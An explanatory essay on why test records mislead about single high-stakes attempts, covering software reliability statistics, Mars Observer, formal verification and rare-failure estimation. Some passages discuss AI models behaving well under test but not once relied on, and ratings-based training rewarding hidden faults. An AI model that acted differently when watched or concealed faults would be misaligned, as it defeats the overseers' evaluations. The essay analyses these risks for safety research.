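Treating all failure probabilities as equally likely is a strong assumption. It means starting out 99.9 per cent confident that the system's failure rate is above one in a thousand uses, which would be implausible for a well-made circuit breaker.

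An engineer with good reasons for confidence needs fewer tests. Suppose she has a credence of θ that the system is practically perfect, and otherwise expects it to fail with probability p. After n clean tests, her credence that it is practically perfect becomes

θ / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If θ is 0.9, she can reach 0.95 confidence with about 0.75/p tests, a quarter of the usual number. But for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that still means about 85,000 years of testing. Her prior credence reduces the testing enough only if it is already nearly as high as the confidence she needs. Ladkin draws the same conclusion from Littlewood and Strigini, that people can become confident through testing that software fails less than once in a million hours only if they start with about that much confidence.

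That confidence has to come from something other than the tests, and the record of careful programming does not provide it. Ladkin reports that good practice left up to one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. The best firm he knew of, Praxis, had achieved 0.04 per thousand on a smart-card project of 100,000 lines, or four defects in all. The program could still be very reliable, since the defects might lie in code that rarely runs, but these figures give little reason to expect a large program to be perfect. Littlewood adds that there was surprisingly little evidence of how reliably the products of any particular development process worked in use. Even good evidence of this kind would describe the average product, and the one about to go into service might be worse.

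### Driverless cars

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the zero-failure formula to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Google's cars drove themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because it would require observing about 96 deaths.

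Even a good fleet could easily fail the 275-million-mile test. One exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance and have only a 5 per cent chance of none. A fleet twice as safe would have a 22 per cent chance of passing, and one ten times as safe would have a 74 per cent chance. Less serious accidents are easier to study because they happen more often. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million miles could be enough to compare rates of injuries or crashes.

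The 12.5-year figure reflects the small fleets of 2016. A thousand cars driving at the same pace would cover 275 million miles in about 15 months. But if they carry passengers, someone has to decide that the cars are safe enough to use before this evidence is available. Developers also keep changing the software, and under Littlewood's cautious rule each change restarts the count of failure-free miles.

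Developers can reduce the first of these problems by deploying cars in stages, so that few people are at risk while confidence is low and each safe stage helps to justify the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this proposal, which comes from Bishop and colleagues, and cites methods for carrying some evidence over from one version of the software to the next. Gradual expansion works for cars because developers can still stop and try again after a crash, terrible though it is.

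### Using only the part of a prior that people can defend

Ordinary Bayesian calculations require a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates, and few people could justify one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that when tests produce few failures or none, the conclusion may depend heavily on details of the prior that the assessor made up. They avoid this by using *conservative Bayesian inference*, in which assessors state only what they can defend, such as 80 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many complete priors fit that statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the system's safety after the tests, and the assessors claim only that much confidence.

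For a clean record, it is easy to see what the worst prior looks like. Suppose the assessors have a credence of θ that the failure rate is no higher than some engineering goal, ε, and want to show that it is below a less demanding limit, p. The worst prior places all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that the goal allows. It places the remaining credence just above p, because an unacceptable system is most likely to pass the tests if it is only slightly unacceptable. After n clean tests, the credence that the rate is below p is at least

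θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose developers aim to make their cars 100 times safer than human drivers, and want 95 per cent credence that the cars are at least as safe as humans. With the human death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, the formula gives these distances:

| Credence beforehand that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
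| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
| 95 per cent | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests that the method could reduce the required testing to a feasible level if prior confidence is fairly high. That is right, but the conclusion then depends mostly on the prior, and a developer who wrongly starts at 95 per cent will claim success without any test driving. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ partly on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check these more thoroughly than software that learns from data. Assessors would then ask how many similar subsystems that passed similar checks later proved free of safety faults. They would still face the reference class problem, because their answer depends on what they count as similar.

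If assessors can defend more details of their prior, they can rule out more of the pessimistic alternatives. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference as the prior becomes complete.

The method is cautious about the prior, but it can still give bad answers if the data or the model of failure is wrong. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car's plans. A log might record four mistakes in 50,000 decisions without recording whether each was a needless intervention or a missed danger. They found that people can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such data even when they try to use it cautiously.

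Repeated tests may also provide less evidence than the same number of different tests. If testers give a program each input ten times, and it always gives the same answer to the same input, then 3,000 successes provide only as much evidence as 300 successes on different inputs. They support a claim of at most one failure in a hundred uses rather than one in a thousand. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to cases in which one result may affect the probability of the next.

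### When an existing record counts

A manufacturer may argue that software is *proven in use*, meaning that its past record, without new tests, shows it is reliable enough for a new purpose. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a client who wants to run critical software on an existing operating system. The client has records of about 100 million hours without a relevant failure. The formula requires only 30 million failure-free hours to support a claim of less than one failure in 10 million hours with 95 per cent confidence.

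Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim because the client counted hours instead of whole sessions, from start-up to shutdown. An operating system's behaviour can depend on everything it has received since start-up, so each session is one test with one very long input. If sessions last a month, 100 million hours amount to only about 140,000 tests. A session is also unlikely ever to repeat exactly, so the client cannot easily show that future sessions will resemble the recorded ones.

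The calculation is valid only if each test is independent of the earlier ones and the failure probability stays constant. Someone must also have detected every failure, and the new use must present the same inputs in the same proportions. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. That combination may be absent from the old records but occur now and then in the new use.

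A test record can also omit a condition in the surroundings that affects the system. The developer of one program assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly when they switched on a GPS jammer.

Ladkin and Littlewood require the old and new inputs to have identical distributions, not just similar ones. This is stricter than necessary for modest claims. Suppose the software starts afresh on each use, and 1 use in 10,000 involves a kind of input missing from the record, while the others follow the old pattern. The new inputs can then add at most 1 in 10,000 to the failure probability. That makes little difference to a claim of one failure in a thousand uses, but it means the record can't support a claim of one in a billion.

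Some systems meet the conditions. Ladkin and Littlewood mention nuclear protection systems that return to the same starting state after each use, so nothing left in memory from one emergency can affect how the system responds to the next. Each activation can therefore count as a separate test.

### What counting can achieve

Testing can be quite powerful when software is small or runs only on demand. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that even a rough estimate can improve a design. Suppose a program and a mechanical device back each other up, the device fails once in 100 uses, and a separate component with no backup fails once in 100,000. If engineers assume the program practically never fails, they will try to improve the separate component. But if they can justify only the claim that the program fails no more than once in 100 uses,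 the pair could fail together once in 10,000 uses, even if their failures are independent, so the engineers should work on the pair first.

Ashmore's test equipment ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, one core could finish in about four hours the 4.6 million failure-free tests needed to claim, with 99 per cent confidence, a failure rate of at most one in a million uses. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. One that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no settings has about 134 million inputs, which 32 cores could cover within a day. Ashmore accepts that testers need a reliable way to check the answers, that the requirements may be wrong, and that his approach will not suit every program. He calls testing for millions of hours barely plausible for software that runs continuously, so his argument does not refute Butler and Finelli's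 conclusion about flight control.

Many decisions also don't need a failure rate nearly as low as one in a billion. At Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, the software that shuts down the reactor was originally required to fail no more than once per 10,000 demands. Littlewood reports that experts thought the evidence supported only one failure per 1,000, but a reassessment of the whole plant's safety found that rate was enough. The plant also had a much simpler backup system. Engineers later ran a test of about 46,000 demands, the scale needed to support the original figure.

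The number of failure-free tests needed before a single attempt depends on how the harm from failure compares with the benefit of success. If failure would do 20 times as much harm as success would do good, the highest acceptable failure probability is 1 in 21. Someone who starts by treating all failure probabilities as equally likely would put the chance of failure at 1/(n + 2) after n failure-free tests. They could go ahead after 20, when that chance is 1 in 22. If failure would do 10,000 times as much harm, they would need about 10,000 failure-free tests. Engineers might be able to operate a valve that many times, but they could not rehearse a Moon landing that often.

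Butler and Finelli's result limits what people can learn by counting successes and failures before a system goes into use. It does not imply that the system is unreliable. They warned in 1993 that disasters were almost certain to become more frequent without major changes in how engineers designed and checked life-critical systems. Littlewood wrote in 2000 that the service records of recent civil aircraft had supported engineers' earlier safety claims, although equally competent engineers had been wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. The aircraft engineers could not have gained that confidence from testing alone, so they had to rely partly on judgement and their knowledge of the design. Knowledge of a design can also help people estimate how likely rare failures are without waiting for them to happen. Backup systems can reduce the risk further, though separately written programs sometimes fail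 on the same inputs.

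## Why safe trials can mislead about the attempt that counts

A run of successful tests supports a prediction about the next use only if that use resembles the tests in every respect that affects failure. The formulas for failure-free tests assume this resemblance. But the real attempt nearly always differs from the tests, so someone has to judge whether the difference matters.

More tests of the same kind don't help with that judgement. Let r be the credence that the attempt resembles the tests closely enough. The overall failure probability is

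r × (failure probability if it does) + (1 − r) × (failure probability if it does not)

Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that the attempt will resemble the tests, and think the system would have a 20 per cent chance of failing if it does not. If 10,000 clean tests have convinced them that the failure probability under test conditions is 1 in 10,000, the total probability of failure is about 1.01 per cent. After a million clean tests it is still about 1 per cent, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the attempt will not resemble the tests. The tests would go equally well whether or not the attempt resembles them, so by Bayes' rule their success should not change the engineers' confidence in the resemblance. To accept a loss 10,000 times as large as the benefit, the engineers would need evidence from outside the tests that made them about 99.95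 per cent confident of the resemblance.

### Conditions that the tests left out

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people test something and those in which they use it. Such a difference probably caused NASA to lose its Mars Observer spacecraft, launched in September 1992.

Mars Observer carried a fuel and an oxidiser that ignite on contact. Before entering orbit around Mars, it had to let high-pressure helium into both tanks through connected pipes, with one-way valves meant to stop the oxidiser from seeping back into them. On 21 August 1993, after eleven months in flight, the spacecraft began this step, and controllers never heard from it again. The Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board (1993) concluded that oxidiser had most probably leaked through the valves during the journey and condensed in the cold pipes. The helium would then have pushed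 the oxidiser into the fuel line, where the two liquids could have burned and burst the tubing.

Engineers had accepted the valves because they resembled valves already in use. But those were used on satellites orbiting the Earth, which did not need leak-proof valves for long periods. The original plan for Mars Observer was also less demanding, since it called for letting in the helium five days after launch. FYI's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) recounts that managers decided in February 1992 to wait until the spacecraft was near Mars. They wanted to avoid a fault seen on the Viking spacecraft, in which small leaks of propellant formed salts that could make the pressure regulator leak. Applying this lesson from Viking meant that the valves had to hold for about 66 times as long as originally planned.

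Yudkowsky argues in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* that no test on Earth could have faithfully reproduced eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. That is true, but a much cruder test could have revealed the danger. After the loss, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested identical valves for at most a few hundred hours. Extrapolating from the results, the Board estimated that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked through during the flight even if no valve had failed, and it considered a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line a serious concern. The engineers could have run such a test beforehand if they had noticed how different the valves' new task was.

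The cause remains uncertain. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that it was especially hard to determine because the spacecraft had switched off its transmitter to protect it from the shock of opening the valves. The Board considered about 60 possible failures and chose the most probable by elimination. When an Air Force laboratory mixed the two propellants in similar pipes, most trials produced no pressure surge, but one with four grams of oxidiser produced a large one. Those trials could not reproduce weightlessness, so the investigators also had to infer what happened in space from tests on the ground.

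### Questions nobody thought to ask

Sometimes the tests match real use well, but the testers measure the wrong thing. John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* describes a hypothetical in which someone asks a future AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that people can build in a garage. The generator works as promised. It can also easily be turned into a bomb, but its owner never asks about that and publishes the plans. More test runs would show only that the generator produces power, and once the plans are in wide use, nobody can withdraw them.

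Wentworth's historical example is leaded petrol. A laboratory test could confirm that it made engines run more smoothly, but the harm to people took much longer to appear. Wentworth says that a test would have needed decades and a large population to reveal the harm, and that society ended up running that test on itself. The comparison with the generator is imperfect, because people already knew that lead was poisonous and could have asked about the exhaust from the start.

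An adviser could suggest better questions, but people also need some way to check the advice. Wentworth describes a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. If one AI adviser tells him the powder will explode, and another says the ritual lets the enemy see distant places, he doesn't know enough to tell which is right. He could make some powder himself, but he would be following dangerous instructions he doesn't understand, from an adviser he may have no reason to trust.

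### Corrections that hide faults

Trial and error can also make the evidence worse. In another of Wentworth's examples, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. They can do this by fixing faults, but it is often easier to stop the program from reporting them. The dashboard shows fewer errors while customers have the same problems, and over time more faults go unnoticed.

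Suppose a program has 100 faults, half of which produce messages. At first, the executive can estimate the total by doubling the number of visible faults. The developers then fix 20 of the visible faults and silence the messages from the other 30. The dashboard now shows no faults, so doubling the count gives an estimate of zero, although 80 remain.

If a company keeps whatever changes make the numbers look better, it will keep some that merely hide problems, even if nobody intends this. Wentworth thinks that training AI systems on human ratings has the same flaw, because it rewards whatever looks good to the raters. He considers the objection that companies constantly create such incentives and humanity has survived. He replies that hidden problems often come to light through disasters, and that people have so far lacked the power to cause one that would kill everyone. Relying on disasters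 to reveal problems is a poor plan when only one attempt is possible.

The example does not show that people should leave visible faults alone. The executive could also keep a separate check, such as calls to randomly chosen customers, and compare the results with the dashboard. If the messages had disappeared but the complaints had not, the executive would know that the developers were hiding faults. The check would stay useful only while nobody could earn a bonus by influencing it.

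### Good behaviour when little is at stake

A person may behave differently depending on how much is at stake in a test. Suppose a lender gives someone a ten-dollar loan and is repaid. An honest borrower would return the money, and so would a dishonest one who valued a good reputation at more than ten dollars. If the lender initially thought the borrower was 50% likely to be honest, a hundred such loans should not change that estimate. But a billion dollars may be worth more to the dishonest borrower than any reputation. He might even have repaid the small loans to be offered the large one.

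People can behave well in trials and then misbehave once someone depends on them, and perhaps AI models that recognise tests can too. A valve may leak under new conditions, but it does not choose when to leak. Yudkowsky's dialogue *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* builds a longer argument on this difference.

### The fund that had always paid

In the dialogue, a spokesperson is selling investments in a fund run by Bernie Bankman. Everyone who withdrew their money after two years received 144 per cent of what they had put in, a return of 20 per cent a year. The spokesperson predicts the same for the next investors and claims to be relying on experience alone. The spokesperson says that anyone who expects something else must be relying on elaborate theories about Bankman's motives and accounts, which nobody can observe.

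An opponent called the Epistemologist accepts the record, though he notes that it leaves out investors who have not yet withdrawn their money. He rejects the inference from the record to the prediction, because nobody has observed the next payment or any guarantee that it will follow from the earlier ones. Bankman may be investing wisely and paying honestly, or he may be paying old investors with new investors' money. Both explanations fit the payments so far, so the belief that he is honest is also a theory about something hidden.

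The spokesperson then boasts that the fund's promise is more scientific than the Epistemologist's suspicion, because a missed payment would refute the promise, while another payment would be compatible with the suspicion. The Epistemologist replies with the example of a coin found in the street. The claim that the coin always lands heads is easier to refute than the claim that it is fair, but that is no reason to believe that it always lands heads.

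The suspicion can survive another payment. Suppose an investor starts with 10 per cent credence that the fund is honest. She assumes that an honest fund would always pay, and that a fraudulent one has an 80 per cent chance of meeting its withdrawals in any two-year period. After three such periods without a missed payment, her credence in honesty rises to only about 18 per cent. She should then give the next payment a probability of about 84 per cent, while still believing that the fund is probably a fraud.

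Another character, the Scientist, proposes a more modest rule: extend observations only within the context where they were made. He would not expect Bankman to keep paying after a nuclear war. The Epistemologist replies that people need a theory to decide what counts as the same context. Someone who suspects fraud could say that all the payments come from the period when the swindler is attracting money, so they are little evidence of what happens when he takes it. But a troublemaker could equally object to using measurements of the electron's mass from before 2025 to predict its mass afterwards, and nobody should accept that objection.

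The Epistemologist thinks simple extrapolation is right for the electron, which has no known parts and about which no other relevant evidence is available. But besides the fund's payment record, investors know that frauds of this kind exist and that hardly anyone reliably earns 20 per cent a year. Yudkowsky is ultimately arguing against the inference that superhuman AI models will be safe because present ones behave well.

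### Which theory to trust

Some readers objected that the spokesperson is a caricature, and that a real empiricist would also look at the returns on other investments and the history of financial fraud, and would reject the fund on that evidence. One reader argued that people who offer such lucrative deals have usually been swindlers, so Bankman probably is one too. Another replied that this argument changes the reference class from Bankman's own payments to everyone who makes such offers, and that choosing between the classes takes theory. That is correct, but evidence about past frauds supports choosing the wider class. The spokesperson's main mistake is to ignore most of the evidence.

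The readers also disagreed about whether anyone argues this way about AI. One reviewer of the dialogue had looked for people who did and found none. Another thought people do so implicitly whenever they end a discussion by calling a danger "hypothetical".

Another objection was that some simple rules of extrapolation work well within their own domains. For example, when all the cases come from the same source, one rule puts the probability that the next case fails at 1/(n + 2) after n successes. This is compatible with the dialogue's main point, because people still need a reason to think that the next case comes from that source, though they often have one.

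The most serious objection is that the parable does not show which theory to trust. Yudkowsky calls the company Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated, so readers know from the start that the suspicious theory is right. In a real dispute, that theory might be the weaker one. An honest fund could face the same accusation, since a patient swindler would have made the same payments. The Epistemologist advises arguing about how the world probably works, which is sensible but helps little when informed people disagree about that.

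Investors could learn more by looking for evidence that only one of the two theories predicts. An honest fund and a fraud may make identical payments, but an audit would find different assets. The test for the lander's valve in the first section was useful for the same reason. Someone who claims that a danger will stay hidden until the attempt should likewise explain what else would be different if the claim were true. If nothing would be different, further evidence cannot settle the matter, and we have to estimate the risk from general knowledge.

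### When success carries over

Yudkowsky would predict a case from the record of similar ones only when there is just one defensible reference class and the new case resembles its members as closely as they resemble one another. His example is estimating when someone will finish their holiday shopping, because this year's shopping differs from earlier years' no more than those years differed from one another. The first use of a new machine seldom meets these conditions, so people need other reasons to believe that the trials are a good guide.

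The best reason to expect a trial to predict the real attempt is that a known mechanism operates in both. Engineers can learn about real crashes from a crash test because the same forces bend the same metal, and they can work out what changes at a higher speed. If Mars Observer's engineers had measured how quickly oxidiser passed through the valves at low temperatures, they could have estimated the leakage over eleven months without waiting that long. Besides the chemistry of the propellants, they needed to understand what was new about the mission, which was the time the valves spent holding back oxidiser in the cold.

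People can also test the premise that trials resemble the real attempt by checking whether their predictions held when conditions changed in the past. If a method of prediction has worked through k changes in conditions, and each change counts as one trial, the formula above gives a 1/(k + 2) chance that it will fail at the next change. After ten successes, the risk is 1 in 12. Reducing it to 1 in 100 would take 98 successes, and few projects go through that many real changes. The calculation also depends on the next change being like the earlier ones. A thousand flights in Earth orbit might add almost nothing to k if none required the valves to hold for months.

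Small changes are usually safer than large ones, but in some systems a small change can cross a threshold and cause a failure. The board investigating the loss of Mars Observer considered whether oxidiser had frozen inside the spacecraft's pressure regulator, which could have jammed the regulator open and burst a tank. Calculations put the regulator no colder than −4°C, about seven degrees above the oxidiser's freezing point, but no sensor had measured its temperature directly. A further drop of eight degrees could have destroyed the spacecraft by freezing oxidiser in the regulator, though the same drop would have been harmless in a warmer part of the spacecraft.

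Dividing a change into small steps helps if people can see the result of each step and stop. The Board thought a more gradual sequence for letting in the helium, with the transmitter left on, might well have allowed controllers to detect and correct a fault before it destroyed the spacecraft. A lender could likewise start with a ten-dollar loan and make each new loan ten times larger, reaching a billion dollars after eight increases. This would expose a borrower willing to steal a thousand dollars, and the lender could bear the loss. But a borrower waiting for the billion would repay every smaller loan, so the lender would need evidence about him other than his repayments.

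## Proof and estimation from a system's design

People who know how a system works can sometimes calculate what it will do in conditions they have never tried. The strictest way to do this is *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification, which is a precise statement of what it must do. A proof can cover every possible input, including those that no one has tested.

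Engineers first write the specification. They then write a mathematical model of the program, which states exactly what each instruction does, and prove that whatever the model does will satisfy the specification. A computer program called a proof checker confirms that every step of the proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. The checker can be small, so people can trust a very long proof without reading it.

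### A valid proof of a faulty program

Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly checking the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the target. The program keeps two positions, *low* and *high*, at the ends of the range still to search. At each step, it calculates the midpoint, (low + high) / 2, compares the item there with the target, and moves one end of the range past it.

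The specification requires the program to return the item's position or report that the item is missing. The proof shows that throughout the search, if the item is in the list, it lies between low and high. This is true at the start, when the range is the whole list. It stays true after each step because the list is sorted, so the discarded part cannot contain the item. The range also shrinks with each step, so the search must end.

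Jon Bentley proved a binary search program correct, and then tested it, in his textbook *Programming Pearls*. Two decades later, *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) reported that the program contained a bug. The version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had the same bug for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

The bug is in the sum of low and high. The proof treats them as ordinary whole numbers, but the program stores them in 32 bits, which cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647. Suppose a list has 1,200,000,001 items, numbered from zero, and the program is looking for the last one. After three steps, low is 1,050,000,001 and high is still 1,200,000,000. Their sum is too large to store, so the computer records it as −2,044,967,295. The midpoint is then negative, and the program tries to read an item that does not exist.

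Programmers can avoid this by calculating low + (high − low) / 2, which gives the same midpoint without the large sum. Bloch also published a fix for C, but had to correct it in 2008 after a reader noticed that the C standard did not guarantee the result when the sum overflowed. The first fix had also relied on a false assumption about how the program would run.

According to *a survey of binary search*, programmers have argued about whether the bug is in the algorithm or in the integer type. Blaming the integer type is reasonable, because Bentley's reasoning was valid for ordinary whole numbers, but the program still crashes. If his model had included the 32-bit limit, the proof would have failed at the faulty line and exposed the bug. Bloch concluded that programmers must test programs as well as prove them correct. But tests in the 1980s would almost certainly not have found this bug,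 because it appears only in lists of about a billion items, which were inconceivable then.

### How verified software has performed

The best-known verified program is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can do). Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced its proof in 2009. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C code, while the proof had about 200,000 lines and took around 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. Testing and other checks had already found 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144. Some of these might never have caused a failure in use, so the count does not measure how much more reliable the kernel became.

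The seL4 proof assumed that the hardware worked, that the start-up code was correct and that the compiler translated the C code correctly. Researchers later removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by proving that the compiled code matched the C code.

Xuejun Yang and colleagues showed in 2011 that compilers can be wrong. They generated random C programs, translated each with several compilers and compared the results. If the translated programs gave different answers, at least one compiler had made a mistake. They reported more than 325 bugs over three years. One of the compilers was CompCert, for which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had proved that most stages preserve a program's meaning. Yang's team found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in a stage that the proof did not cover. Leroy then extended the proof to more of that stage. In about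 six years of processor time, Yang's team found no wrong code from the newer version, though they found such errors in every other compiler they tested.

Two other CompCert bugs resembled the one in binary search. The model of one processor left out the size limit on a number inside an instruction, so CompCert sometimes produced instructions that the processor could not represent. The bugs did little harm because the next program in the chain rejected those instructions.

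In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistaken assumptions in three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers and must keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs by reading the code and testing it. Eleven were in the unverified code that connected the verified part to the network and the disk, three in the specifications, and two in the verification tools. They also searched for bugs in the verified protocols but found none.

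These studies are good evidence that machine-checked proofs remove the errors they address. They do not establish the failure probability of a verified system, because nobody knows how many bugs the searches missed or how often those bugs would cause a failure. But someone with a single attempt can still use the pattern to focus their search on the specification and the places where verified code meets something else.

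AI models have made the proofs themselves easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave general-purpose language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but only 27 per cent of those in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Nobody needs to trust the model that wrote a proof, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. A weak specification is still dangerous, though. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI model can quickly prove that it does.

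### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes similar guarantees for AI systems that act in the world. The guarantees would need a *world model*, which describes how the surroundings respond to the AI system, and a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* would prove that the system meets the specification in the world model, or calculate a reliable upper limit on the probability that it does not.

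For an AI system that lands a spacecraft, the world model might include gravity, the engines' thrust and winds of up to 30 metres per second. The specification might require a landing speed below 2 metres per second. The verifier would have to show that the system meets this requirement under every combination of conditions the model allows.

One objection is that nobody can model everything an AI system might affect. Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs apply to models, not to the world, and that the physical world is too complicated to model and measure well enough for strong guarantees. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the intended use, and that where possible it should allow for more than people expect to happen. For example, the lander's engineers could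 assume winds twice as strong as any on record.

This works for a known quantity with an uncertain value, but not for a cause that nobody included. A model of Mars Observer could have allowed for a wide range of temperatures and still left out the danger if it represented the valves as perfectly sealed. The world model may omit something important however low a failure probability the verifier proves, just as the real attempt may differ from the tests however many of them succeed.

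The specification is also difficult to get right because harm to people, unlike landing speed, is hard to define. The proposal allows several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, so engineers can require a system to satisfy many versions of what they want. This protects against a mistake in one version, though all of them could omit the same danger, such as the possibility of turning a fusion generator into a bomb.

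Critics also doubt that anyone can verify a large neural network, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training. The proposal requires only an upper limit on the failure probability, which is easier to establish than a full proof, but engineers still need a way to calculate it. They could also check the network's output instead of the network itself. For example, a simple program could confirm that a proposed flight path stays within the lander's limits, regardless of how the network produced it. This is the most practical version of the idea, but it only works if people can recognise a safe plan.

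### Calculating the probability of a rare failure

Often a failure is improbable but not impossible, so nobody can prove that it will never happen. Suppose a machine fails only when twenty independent conditions hold at once, and each holds in half of all runs. The failure probability is then (1/2)²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. By the formula for failure-free tests, testers would need about 3.1 million runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

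Someone who knows about the twenty conditions can measure each of them separately. In 10,000 runs, each condition will hold about 5,000 times, and its measured frequency will typically be wrong by about 1 per cent. Multiplying the twenty frequencies then gives the failure probability with a typical error of about 4.5 per cent. Testers who only counted failures would need to see about 500 of them to be as accurate, which would take more than 500 million runs.

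The calculation relies on the conditions being independent. If all we know is that each condition holds half the time, the probability that they all hold could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Suppose a power surge makes all twenty hold in 1 run out of 100,000. Each condition still holds almost exactly half the time, but the machine now fails about once in 91,000 runs, more than eleven times as often as calculated. Even so, 10,000 runs would have about a 90 per cent chance of including no failure.

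Checking every pair of conditions might not reveal the problem either. Suppose six hidden coins determine all twenty conditions. Each condition depends on the first coin and a different subset of the other five, and holds when an odd number of its coins show heads. Each condition then holds half the time, and knowing whether one holds doesn't help predict any other. But all twenty hold when the first coin shows heads and the rest show tails, which happens on average once in every 64 tosses of the six coins. That is about 16,000 times as often as the simple calculation predicts.

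The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit group that works on AI alignment, gives a similar example in *Competing with sampling*. An AI model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Seeing a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸ random samples, but ARC says that about 3 million would be enough to estimate the three probabilities and multiply them. That is optimistic, since a million samples have a 37 per cent chance of including no example of a given condition. With 100 million samples, still far fewer than 10¹⁸, the estimate would have a typical error of about 17 per cent.

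### Heuristic arguments

Mathematicians often treat quantities as independent until they find a reason not to. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether this habit could become a precise method. They imagine a *heuristic estimator*, a procedure that takes a quantity and some arguments about it and returns a best estimate. Further arguments can change the estimate, whereas a valid proof stays valid. For the machine with twenty conditions, the estimator would start at 1 in 1,048,576 and move to about 1 in 91,000 if someone pointed out the power surge.

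*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) mentions an argument of this kind that Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam gave in 1971 for Fermat's last theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A simple version treats aⁿ + bⁿ as a random number of its size. Ignoring constant factors, there are X² pairs (a, b) in which the larger number is between X and 2X, and each sum has a 1/Xⁿ⁻¹ chance of being a perfect nth power. The expected number of solutions in that range is therefore about X³⁻ⁿ.

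When n is 4, this number halves each time X doubles, so we should expect few solutions or none among large numbers. When n is 3, it stays the same as X grows, so by this argument we should expect infinitely many solutions. In fact there are none, which mathematicians knew about two centuries before anyone proved the full theorem. The argument fails for cubes because it leaves out algebraic relations between them, which play the same role as the power surge in the machine.

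Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any estimator could accept the good arguments of this kind without also accepting spurious ones. For example, someone could mention only the connections that lower the estimated risk. Before a single attempt, people who assume independence also need evidence that they would have found any important connection, because finding none tells them very little if they have barely looked.

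### Searching for failures

People can also estimate the probability of a rare failure by making it common in tests and then correcting for the change. This is called *importance sampling*. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x, and q(x) is its probability in the altered tests, each failure counts as p(x) / q(x) of a failure. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of tests.

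Suppose testers alter the machine so that each of its twenty independent conditions holds 90 per cent of the time. It will then fail in about 12 per cent of runs. Each failure has a weight of (0.5 / 0.9)²⁰, or about 7.8 in a million, and multiplying the failure rate by this weight gives the correct answer of about 1 in 1,048,576. With a thousand runs, the typical error is about 8.5 per cent. But if the machine is also subject to the rare power surge, and the testers do not make surges more common, a thousand runs will almost certainly include none. The testers will get the same answer as before, with the same apparent precision, but it will be more than eleven times too low.

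*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared importance sampling with methods that study a model's internal workings. Each method had to estimate how often a small language model would choose a particular rare word or word fragment as its next output. Importance sampling searched for inputs that produced the rare output. The other methods, called *activation extrapolation*, fitted a probability distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolated to the rare output. Both approaches were better than ordinary random sampling, but importance sampling was the best. This was a disappointing result for ARC, where Wu and Hilton worked, because its programme depends on understanding how a model produces its outputs.

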